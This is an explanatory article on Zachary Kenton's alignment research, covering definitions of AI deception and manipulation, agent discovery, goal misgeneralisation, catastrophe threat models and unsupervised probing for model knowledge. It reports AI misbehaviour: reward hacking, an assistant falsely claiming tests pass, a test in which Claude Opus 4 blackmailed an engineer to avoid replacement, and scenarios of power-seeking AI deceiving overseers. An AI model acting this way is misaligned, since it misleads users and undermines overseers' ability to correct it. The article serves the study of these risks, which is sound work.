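# Zachary Kenton's work on language-agent alignment and scalable oversight

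## How did Kenton come to argue that text-only AI can be misaligned?

Zachary Kenton is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Much of his work concerns language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Developers often train these models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The reward is usually an imperfect measure of what the designer wants, so a system can score well while doing something its designer never intended.

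Kenton came to the subject from physics. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and in 2017 completed a PhD on string theory and cosmology at Queen Mary University of London. Before joining DeepMind, he worked as a data scientist, visited the Montreal institute MILA under Yoshua Bengio, assisted Owain Evans at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and held a postdoctoral post in Yarin Gal's machine-learning group, also at Oxford. Nearly all his published views appear in joint papers and are shared with his co-authors. The exceptions are a few comments he has posted in his own name on an alignment forum, mostly to clarify those papers.

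### Agents in unfamiliar situations

At Oxford Kenton studied how trained systems behave in situations that their training did not cover. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), which he wrote with Angelos Filos, Evans and Gal, concerns agents that learn in a limited number of environments and then have to act in new ones. Kenton and his co-authors used a gridworld, a simple board on which an agent moves square by square towards a goal and can step into lava, and CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs towards a coin past deadly hazards. They counted entering the lava or dying on a hazard as a catastrophe, a worse failure than missing the goal.

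In the workshop version of the study, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) reported that standard agents did not reliably avoid catastrophes on unseen boards, even after performing almost perfectly on 1,000 training boards. They then trained an ensemble of networks to estimate the value of each action and averaged the results, so that one network's overconfident estimate would count for less. They also trained a classifier to recognise dangerous actions and block them. In the gridworld, these changes reduced catastrophes significantly but did not eliminate them. In CoinRun, the harder setting, similar methods brought no significant reduction, but the ensemble's uncertainty still helped predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a few steps, and therefore when the agent should call a human for help.

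Kenton was fifth of nine authors on *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019), which applied a similar idea to medicine. A network screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and refers its most uncertain cases to a doctor. The best method classified 85.3% of images correctly when it handled all of them, and 92.4% of the rest when it referred the most uncertain half. Referring a random half left accuracy at about 85%. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), Band, Rudner and colleagues still judged that Bayesian methods, which try to measure a network's uncertainty, fell short of their promise for safety-critical uses.

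### The turn to text

The danger in these studies was a bad move or a wrong diagnosis. At DeepMind, Kenton turned to language agents, which *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines as machine-learning systems whose only actions are natural-language text. Kenton was the paper's first author, with Tom Everitt, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel, Vladimir Mikulik and Geoffrey Irving. They ran no experiments of their own and based their argument on definitions and on cases that other researchers had published.

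Earlier writing on alignment mostly considered "delegate" agents, which act in the world on a person's behalf, such as cleaning robots. In 2016, Dario Amodei and others claimed that speech and recommendation systems had relatively little potential to cause harm. Kenton and colleagues disagreed, arguing that language is a good medium for deceiving people and that a sufficiently intelligent language agent might persuade its human gatekeepers to give it internet access or control of machinery.

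They also had practical reasons to start with text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had shown how fast text systems were improving, and companies can deploy software more quickly than physical products. They accepted that an agent limited to text is arguably safer than a robot, and took this as a reason to study it first, since a more restricted agent should be easier to control. People can also follow an explanation in words more easily than one inferred from a robot's movements, although designers would still have to give the agent an incentive to explain itself truthfully.

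The closest precursor was a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on "Oracle AI", a confined system that only answers questions. They assumed a machine at least as intelligent as a human. Kenton and his colleagues dropped that assumption, which let them discuss flawed models that already existed as well as hypothetical stronger ones.

### How the specification goes wrong

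Kenton and his co-authors attribute misalignment to misspecification, a gap between what the designer intended and what they implemented. They use "specification" broadly to cover the data and the training algorithm as well as the reward, following a 2020 DeepMind article on specification gaming that Kenton co-wrote. They treat misspecification as an accidental mistake by the designer, which can occur at three points.

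A model trained on web pages learns from the prejudice and factual errors they contain. There is too much text for designers to check by hand, and Kenton and his coauthors expected automatic filters to remove only part of the problem. They also foresaw that text written by models would spread online and enter later training sets, which could make models more confident in their own output.

The training process can cause misalignment whatever the data contain. If a question-answering system earns reward for accurate predictions, and its answers can affect the events it predicts, training favours self-fulfilling prophecies because they make prediction easier. For example, a forecast of a bank run might help to cause one.

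Distributional shift occurs when an agent meets inputs after training that differ from those it learned from, as the gridworld agents did on new boards. The designer may never have considered how the agent should handle them. One tester asked GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, and it gave an equally senseless answer when it should have objected to the question. Showing the model examples of good replies to nonsense helped in some cases but failed in many others. Kenton and colleagues also worried that a capable agent might keep pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions, a problem now called goal misgeneralisation.

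Kenton and his colleagues discussed four kinds of bad behaviour that can result: objective gaming, harmful content, deception and manipulation. Objective gaming means exploiting errors in the stated objective; when the objective is a reward, researchers now usually call it reward hacking. In one published experiment, a model learned to write summaries that scored highly with a second model, which predicted human ratings. Eventually the summaries still scored well with the predictor, but people rated them badly. In another, negotiating bots were rewarded for striking deals and were not penalised for using language humans could not understand, so they developed one. Kenton and his colleagues conceded that most known cases involved delegate agents, such as a boat in a video game that went round in circles to collect points.

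Harmful content covers discriminatory output, dangerous information and bad advice. Kenton and his coauthors could cite examples from existing models. When a group of doctors tried GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients, with no intent to misuse it, it was asked whether the patient should commit suicide and answered "I think you should".

### Defining deception and manipulation

For deception the authors needed a definition that they could apply to a machine, and they adapted one from the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, who study animal signals. An AI system deceives a human when:

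1. the human registers something, Y, from the system, which may include the withholding of a signal;
2. the human responds in a way that (a) benefits the system and (b) would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
3. X is not the case.

A coding assistant might report that a program passes all its tests. The user believes the report and approves the work, which earns the assistant reward. If the program actually fails its tests, the assistant has deceived the user. Kenton and his coauthors added the words about withholding a signal to Searcy and Nowicki's definition. Searcy and Nowicki had left out silence because most studies of animal signals concern aggression or mating, where nobody expects cooperation, whereas people do expect an aligned assistant to cooperate.

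The definition does not require the system to intend to cause a false belief, or to have beliefs at all. Kenton and colleagues chose this "functional" view because attributing intent is difficult for existing systems and might remain so for later ones. Asking a model what it is trying to do would not establish its intent, since nobody would know whether to trust the reply.

The definition of deception partly replaces intent with benefit to the system. Kenton and his co-authors measure that benefit by the training objective, as higher reward or lower prediction error, or by the goal that the system appears to pursue in unfamiliar situations. Requiring a benefit separates deception from error, a distinction they drew for a practical reason. Designers can't remove every error, because errors have many causes, including chance. But they control what the system benefits from, and can try to ensure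 that it doesn't benefit from falsehoods.

A model that gives the wrong date for a battle has only made a mistake if it gains nothing from the reader's response. But if raters reward the wrong date because it sounds authoritative, the answer meets the definition of deception, even if nothing inside the model resembles a wish to mislead. Critics could fairly find that counterintuitive, but the definition is useful to someone choosing a reward because it identifies falsehoods that training will reinforce.

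The definition of deception also covers white lies, since it applies whether or not the human benefits. An assistant that praises a dull speech to calm a nervous speaker, and earns a good rating for it, has deceived the speaker. Kenton and colleagues wanted people to know whether an AI's statements are true, and thought that a system could usually help its user without deceiving them.

Manipulation gave them more trouble, because philosophers have no agreed account of it. Some hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Others treat it as trickery that induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, but this leaves out charm and peer pressure. A third account describes it as pressure, which leaves out the tricks. The authors joined the accounts with an "or". A language agent's communication is manipulative if:

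1. the human takes in something that the agent communicates; and
2. the human's response is (a) to the agent's advantage and (b) due to at least one of these causes:
   - the communication has bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
   - the human has adopted a faulty mental state; or
   - the agent presses the human by imposing a cost on refusal.

Again, the definition requires a benefit to the agent but not intent. Because any one of the causes it lists is enough, it also covers the doubtful cases from every account of manipulation it combines. Read literally, it counts a sad story as manipulative, because the reader grieves for someone who never existed, keeps reading and gives a high rating, which benefits the agent. Graphic warnings about smoking raise the same difficulty. The authors acknowledged that their definition might catch moving stories, jokes and plot twists, and called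 its breadth "a notable downside". They suggested that some of these cases would be excluded if the agent made clear that it was providing entertainment. They defended the breadth by arguing that a safety researcher would rather notice too many such behaviours than too few, and that calling something manipulative did not settle whether it was wrong.

Neither definition provides a way to detect the behaviour it describes. Kenton and his co-authors knew of no work on recognising deception in general AI-written text, and said attempts to measure manipulation were at an early stage. They had some hope for debate as a possible remedy, in which two AI players argue against each other before a judge.

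### The wider list of harms

*Alignment of Language Agents* deliberately left out harm that people cause on purpose. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) covered it later that year. Kenton was eleventh of the 23 authors, and Weidinger, Gabriel and Irving also worked on both papers. This longer survey describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity, information hazards, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-computer interaction, and a group covering automation, unequal access and the environment.

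Weidinger and colleagues also marked each risk in the survey as "observed" or "anticipated" to show how firm the evidence was. They listed stereotyping as observed, and cheaper disinformation, more persuasive fraud, help with writing malicious code and the exploitation of user trust as anticipated. On user trust, they pointed out that people disclose more to a chatbot that seems human, and that a system could steer a conversation towards private matters. They excluded risks that depended on capabilities several years away, and referred readers to *Alignment of Language Agents* for some of those.

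### Reception and the question of intent

*AI Alignment and LLMs* (Wood-Thomas, 2022), a lecture for a Princeton course on large language models, based part of its introduction to alignment on the 2021 alignment paper. It presented the paper's statement of the "behaviour alignment problem", which Kenton and colleagues had taken from earlier DeepMind work. By the time of the forum essay *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the paper's main term, "language agent", could also mean a system that uses a language model to plan and act. A commenter objected that an earlier paper had already given the phrase another meaning.

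"Alignment of Language Agents" discusses the main rival to its definition of deception. The biologist Marc Hauser had already distinguished functional deception from intentional deception, in which the signaller must intend to give the receiver a false belief. The intentional definition is closer to everyday speech, and it would not count a model as deceptive merely because raters happened to reward its mistakes. But an investigator using it must first show that the model has something like beliefs and intentions. The functional definition doesn't require this, though "benefit" becomes hard to define once training is over and no reward follows from what the user does. The investigator must then rely on the goal the model seems to have, which is fairly close to asking what it intends.

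### What models have done since

The restriction to text has largely disappeared, since models now routinely run code and operate software through tools. Kenton and colleagues had called the boundary fuzzy because anyone could connect a language agent's output to physical equipment. Developers gave models these tools to make them useful, so the models did not have to persuade anyone to grant them access.

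A 2025 test of Claude Opus 4 comes close to the "pressure" clause. In the model's system card, Anthropic described a scenario in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, even in 84% of runs where the emails stated that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice besides blackmail and accepting its replacement, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The case also shows the difficulty with benefit, because no training reward depended on whether the engineer gave in.

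Google now includes objective gaming in its safety testing. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's approach to safety and security for Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The alignment assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Kenton and his co-authors had used the term "specification gaming" in 2020 for what the 2021 paper calls objective gaming. In 2021 they could offer only a couple of examples of it in language agents.

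Developers now test for manipulation too, but as a form of misuse. Google DeepMind (2026) has introduced an exploratory "critical capability level" for it, a threshold meant to identify models that people could misuse to systematically change others' beliefs and behaviour, possibly causing severe harm. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro for this. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, beside cyberattacks and weapons, as does Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon. The 2021 paper was instead about manipulation that nobody asked for, which a model learns because training rewards it.

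In the summer of 2026, Anthropic researchers ran simulations to search for serious failures in models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. They made a similar distinction between "harmful compliance", where a model carries out a user's harmful request, and "agentic misalignment", where it acts on its own motivations (Anthropic, 2026). Kenton and his co-authors had written their definitions so that they didn't depend on a model having motivations of its own.

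## How can we tell whether a system is an agent, and what goal it pursues?

To apply the 2021 definitions of deception and manipulation to a trained system, an investigator has to work out whether it pursues a goal and, if so, which one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed an experimental test for both. Kenton was first author of both papers, and Tom Everitt, the last of the six authors on the 2022 paper, had also worked on the 2021 one.

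### Why the labels matter

Everitt and others had developed a way to analyse AI designs with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. The modeller marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities, the quantities that a decision-maker tries to increase. Researchers use the diagram to work out what a system would have an incentive to influence, ideally before anyone builds it. But modellers often assigned these labels without much justification, and a wrong label can make an unsafe design look safe.

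Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had pointed out such a case in 2019. In a common reinforcement-learning design, one component (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) uses those predictions to choose actions. A modeller might reasonably treat the critic as the only decision-maker. Since the critic's only goal is to predict accurately, the diagram then wrongly implies that the system doesn't aim to influence the reward. Kenton and his co-authors showed that their method finds two agents, the actor and the critic, each with its own utility. This rules out the mistaken analysis, but they had no theory of incentives for several agents to replace it.

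Their other case was Everitt's own proposal for recommendation systems, which may push users towards extreme views because people with extreme views are easier to predict. He and others had suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. They had concluded from a diagram that the system would then have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues found the diagram ambiguous. If engineers fit the user model to past clicks, as they commonly do, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predicted clicks and therefore what the system learns to recommend, so the system adapts to its own influence on people.

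### The definition and the mouse

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water as well as a plug would, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. Under an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and others, a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of an objective. That definition depends only on actual behaviour, so it could wrongly count the rock as an agent.

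The paper's main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy: the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

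and if it chooses left, the chance is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

Suppose an experimenter lowers the chance of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials. The two totals swap, so a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. A clockwork mouse that always went right would have found as much cheese before the change, but it would keep going right afterwards.

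To turn this into a procedure, "Discovering Agents" separates two levels of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens in one run: the mouse's choice, its new position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which governs how it depends on the object-level variables that directly affect it. The mechanism for the position is the 0.75 chance of moving as intended, the mechanism for the cheese is the 0.9 chance that it lies on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Pushing the mouse to the left in one run changes an object-level variable and gives the mouse no chance to adapt, but changing the ice in every run changes a mechanism, so the mouse can learn a new rule.

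The decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. The authors capture this difference with what they call a terminal edge. A link from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V is terminal if:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting any other object-level variable; and
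2. V's mechanism no longer responds once the experimenter has stopped V from affecting any other object-level variable.

The link from the ice to the decision rule fails condition 1. If the mouse knows that its position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese, it has no reason to care how often it slips. The link from the cheese passes condition 1 because nothing else in the model depends on the cheese. It also passes condition 2 because, if the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up, the mouse has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves.

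One algorithm finds the links by holding all variables but two fixed, varying one of the two and checking whether the other changes. It then applies the two conditions. A second algorithm uses the result to label each variable a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, a utility if one runs out of it, and chance otherwise. Decisions and utilities joined by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the example, the second algorithm correctly labels the mouse's choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the position chance.

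### Where the method can fail

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram, given five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, causal paths from decisions to utilities tie its variables together, and no such path ties them to another agent's.
- Agents always choose the best available policy, even after the experimenter changes the mechanisms.
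- When several policies are equally good, an agent picks among them in a fixed order.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The authors thought the first of these was the most likely to exclude interesting cases. When a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, the method merges them into one agent. It also misses an agent whose action affects only another agent's payoff, even if the other agent's response affects the first. The assumption that agents choose optimally is also demanding, since a real system may notice a change and still respond badly. The authors work through their examples by reasoning and don't run the procedure on a trained system.

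The method also takes the list of variables as given. Kenton and his co-authors illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its reading. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the reading is the utility. Leaving out the reading makes the thermometer the utility, and leaving out the blueprint makes it a decision. They accept that what counts as a decision depends on the modeller's frame. The abstract of the 2023 journal version, reproduced in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

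Under this definition, a designed or trained system may not be an agent by itself but may be one when considered together with the process that produced it. An existing thermostat would carry on as before if the heater started to cool the room, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. "Discovering Agents" says the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning. Once training stops, the policy is frozen and generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Today's language models complicate this because, even with frozen weights, they can change their plans when told in the prompt that a tool now works differently. To that extent, they pass the test without retraining.

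Ryan Carey, who also works with causal diagrams, commented on Kenton's forum post about *Discovering Agents* (2022) that the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents. He argued that nobody has a formal way to decide which parts of a physical system count as a policy, and asked whether a spinal reflex would count as one. Everitt replied that a reflex reflects an "agentic decision by evolution", much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He hoped to develop an account of "proper agents", such as humans, that can adapt without going through evolution or training again. The definition survives this reply, but someone assessing a finished AI model mostly wants to know what the model will do by itself.

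Another commenter, Algon, asked how much computation the method would need. Kenton answered that he hadn't considered this in great detail, but thought the running time grew with the square of the number of variables. If that was too slow, researchers could merge variables into coarser ones. He expected that they could still tell whether the system contained any agent, though not how many, but he had no results to confirm this. His estimate matches the number of pairs to compare, but to rule out a link between two variables, the basic procedure in the paper also has to try every setting of all the others. With 20 yes-or-no variables, that means up to 262,144 settings for each pair. The paper notes that more efficient methods exist but require further assumptions.

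Everitt replied that practical algorithms were "almost irrelevant" to the work's main value, clarifying concepts. When a reader objected that the paper repeatedly mentions experiments and empirical data, Everitt conceded that he had slightly overstated this. To him, the important point was that someone could in principle run the experiment.

### From yes or no to a matter of degree

Two of Kenton's co-authors, MacDermott and Everitt, later worked without him on measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) noted that *Discovering Agents* requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand and only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. Their score measures how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some level of skill, than by assuming that it chooses at random.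 In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can see where the cheese is. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that picks at random scores zero.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned to language models and tried to separate effort from ability. They defined goal-directedness as

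(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance at full use of the model's abilities − random performance).

They estimated how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities by testing it on each part of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool as often as it liked. Models took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job, and often built worse towers as a result. In a longer task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and carried on without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities. These models date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little about current models from their scores.

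*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) supplements tests of behaviour with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. In the behavioural tests, irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected the agent, while changes to the environment that left the task equally difficult did not.

The 2025 measure covers only the goal stated in the prompt, so it can't show whether a model is pursuing a different one. The 2024 measure can compare candidate goals, but it relies on behaviour in one set of conditions, where two goals may lead to the same actions. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might distinguish a system's true goal from one that happens to match the same behaviour.

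### The right reward and the wrong goal

Training can leave the same ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studied systems that received correct feedback in training and then competently pursued the wrong goal in new situations. Kenton was the last of its seven authors. The paper's definition requires the system to be able to do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, but to behave in a way that fits some other goal. It doesn't require the system to represent that goal internally or to want anything.

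In one example from reinforcement learning, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for correct visits and lost reward for wrong ones. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than one moving at random, although it received its past rewards as an input and could in principle have detected the losses. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They counted this as a loss of ability because the agent no longer pursued any goal well.

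The other example used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and involved no reinforcement learning. The prompt contained ten example dialogues in which the computer asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has none, it output "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied. All ten examples fitted both the intended goal of computing the answer with as few questions as possible and the goal of asking at least one question first.

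A wrong reward causes a different problem. The video-game boat that circled to collect points was doing what its reward favoured, so the designers needed to correct the reward. The sphere-visiting agent's reward was already correct, but training hadn't distinguished visiting the spheres in order from following the partner. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented the failure in a version of CoinRun, the platform game Kenton had used in 2019. But designers can't foresee every feature of the world that stays constant in training and changes later.

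The two causes can be hard to separate. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and done the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers directly. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided. They also cautioned that they had designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so these are weak evidence of how often it happens. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses the distinction to explain how training could produce misaligned agents, and adds that both failures can occur together.

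### Routes to catastrophe

Kenton and seven DeepMind colleagues used the same distinction to sort arguments that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They published two posts on 1 November 2022. *Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022) assessed the existing arguments, and *Clarifying AI X-risk* classified them by technical cause and by path to harm.

The technical cause could be specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or both. Kenton and his co-authors counted a failure as specification gaming if the system received bad feedback on its actual training data. They defined good feedback as rewarding exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. They acknowledged the drawback that one bad rating among millions would put a failure in this category even if it made no difference. Harm could come from a single system that seeks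 power to achieve an unintended goal, or from complicated interactions among many systems that society depends on and can't easily stop.

Five of the arguments they reviewed, including those of Joseph Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo, combined both technical causes with power-seeking. The team then asked which route a catastrophe from misaligned AI would most likely take if one occurred. They chose the same combination, in which an AI that plans towards an unintended goal seeks power and deceives its overseers. They considered Cotra's account the closest to their own. They also found that the literature had no account of a catastrophe in which goal misgeneralisation caused harm through many interacting systems.

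Michael Cohen, whose argument the review covered, disputed three of the weaknesses it listed. Kenton replied that the team had judged each argument by how well it helped them choose research projects, and promised to add a note saying so. He still thought Cohen should be clearer about what kind of AI system he had in mind. Cohen's scenario involves an agent that takes control of its own reward, and Kenton asked whether goal misgeneralisation wouldn't make the agent likely to pursue something else. He also asked why the agent would need all available energy to protect its computer, when a limited amount might be enough.

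A commenter on *Clarifying AI X-risk* argued that the team's preferred route to catastrophe assumed too much. Training on human ratings rewards answers that fool the raters, the commenter said, so a model could learn to deceive people without planning or seeking power. Companies would still put such systems in charge of much of the economy because doing so would be profitable. A co-author, speaking only personally, guessed that a catastrophe with explicit deception was about 20 times as likely as one without it. The co-author also thought explicit deception was more useful to study, because the AI must in some sense know that its action isn't what its designers intended, and researchers might find a way to extract that knowledge. The commenter doubted that the deception would always be visible inside the model, since training could instil habits that mislead people without the model representing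 them as deceptive.

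## Can a model's knowledge be found without labelled answers?

If researchers could read a model's knowledge directly, they could compare it with what the model writes and catch some of its deception. Kenton, Sebastian Farquhar and Vikrant Varma were equal first authors, listed in random order, of *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). The paper uses "knowledge" as shorthand for the information about the world in a model's weights that lets it predict successfully. It calls a model dishonest when its output contradicts this knowledge, whereas the 2021 definition of deception doesn't require the system to know anything.

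In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about the paper, Varma (2024) explained that developers may train a model to perform well without understanding how it does so, and then need a way to check what the model says it knows. They could train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false, but people can't label answers they don't know. The labels should also record what the model knows, which may differ from what people believe.

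### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without labels. They reasoned that a model's representation of truth should obey logic, so that a statement and its negation have probabilities that add up to one, and that few other features inside the model would do the same. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

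1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻) form a contrast pair.
2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Normalise the two groups separately, by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and likewise for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word. Burns and colleagues usually also rescaled the activations.
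4. Train a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability p between 0 and 1 that the text is true.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term measures consistency. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, their sum exceeds one by 0.1, and the term is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. A probe could satisfy this term by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. It is 0.25 for a probe that always answers 0.5, and 0.04 for the probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2.

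To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5. Training uses no labels, but the loss doesn't determine whether a high average means "yes" or "no". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues therefore scored both readings against the labelled answers and kept the better one.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards any one answer, averaged 67.2%, and a supervised probe averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS still reached 83.8% on UnifiedQA, which suggested that it was finding something other than what the model would output.

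### Why the loss doesn't single out knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues proved that features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the CCS loss equally well. Take any yes-or-no feature h of a question q, for example h(q) = 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if not. Consider a probe that outputs h(q) for the "Yes" text and 1 − h(q) for the "No" text. Substituting these into the loss gives

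consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The loss can't go below zero, so the probe is optimal. Its averaged answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, which means it classifies questions by counting letters.

The first theorem covers probes that output exactly 0 or 1, which a real CCS probe can only approach. The second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. Any probe can be changed to match any other way of sorting the questions into yes and no by replacing both of its probabilities with one minus their value wherever its answer disagrees. For example, a pair of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency term at 0.01.

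Farquhar and colleagues had to correct the confidence term so that it would stay the same as well. The original term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so a probe forced to give the same output for every question would do best with 0.4. Their version squares the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). With this change, for any probe and any possible classification of the questions, there is a probe that produces that classification with the same loss as the original probe.

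The two theorems undermine the original argument for CCS, because the loss itself gives no reason to expect CCS to find knowledge rather than something else. Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can express a given classification, or that training will find it, since both depend on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. Experiments are needed to determine whether CCS finds knowledge in practice.

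### What the probes found

The team tested T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version tuned to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, a larger DeepMind model. They compared CCS with two standard label-free methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS changed only the probe's starting weights.

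In the first experiment, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones in the IMDb dataset. The team added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50% with them. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by their last word instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, some with 100% accuracy.

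CCS could learn this even though "Banana" ends both texts in a pair. A probe that detected only the word would give both texts the same probability and do badly on consistency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Models appear to represent some combinations of features separately, such as whether exactly one of "the label is positive" and "the last word is Banana" is true. That combination differs within each pair, so it can satisfy the loss.

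The effect varied with the model and data. On DBpedia, where the task is to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still did well with Chinchilla, while CCS found the topic with some seeds and the random word with others. The distraction affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other two models.

The next experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews, gave her a randomly chosen opinion that the review was positive or negative, and asked for the model's own answer. The label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The effect was clear after one statement of her opinion with Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several with T5-FLAN-XXL.

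A third prompt only implied Alice's opinion. In its worked examples, Alice identified topics correctly except when the text was about a company, where she gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. On Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate. The probes didn't fail this way on T5-FLAN-XXL, and on T5-11B they had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else.

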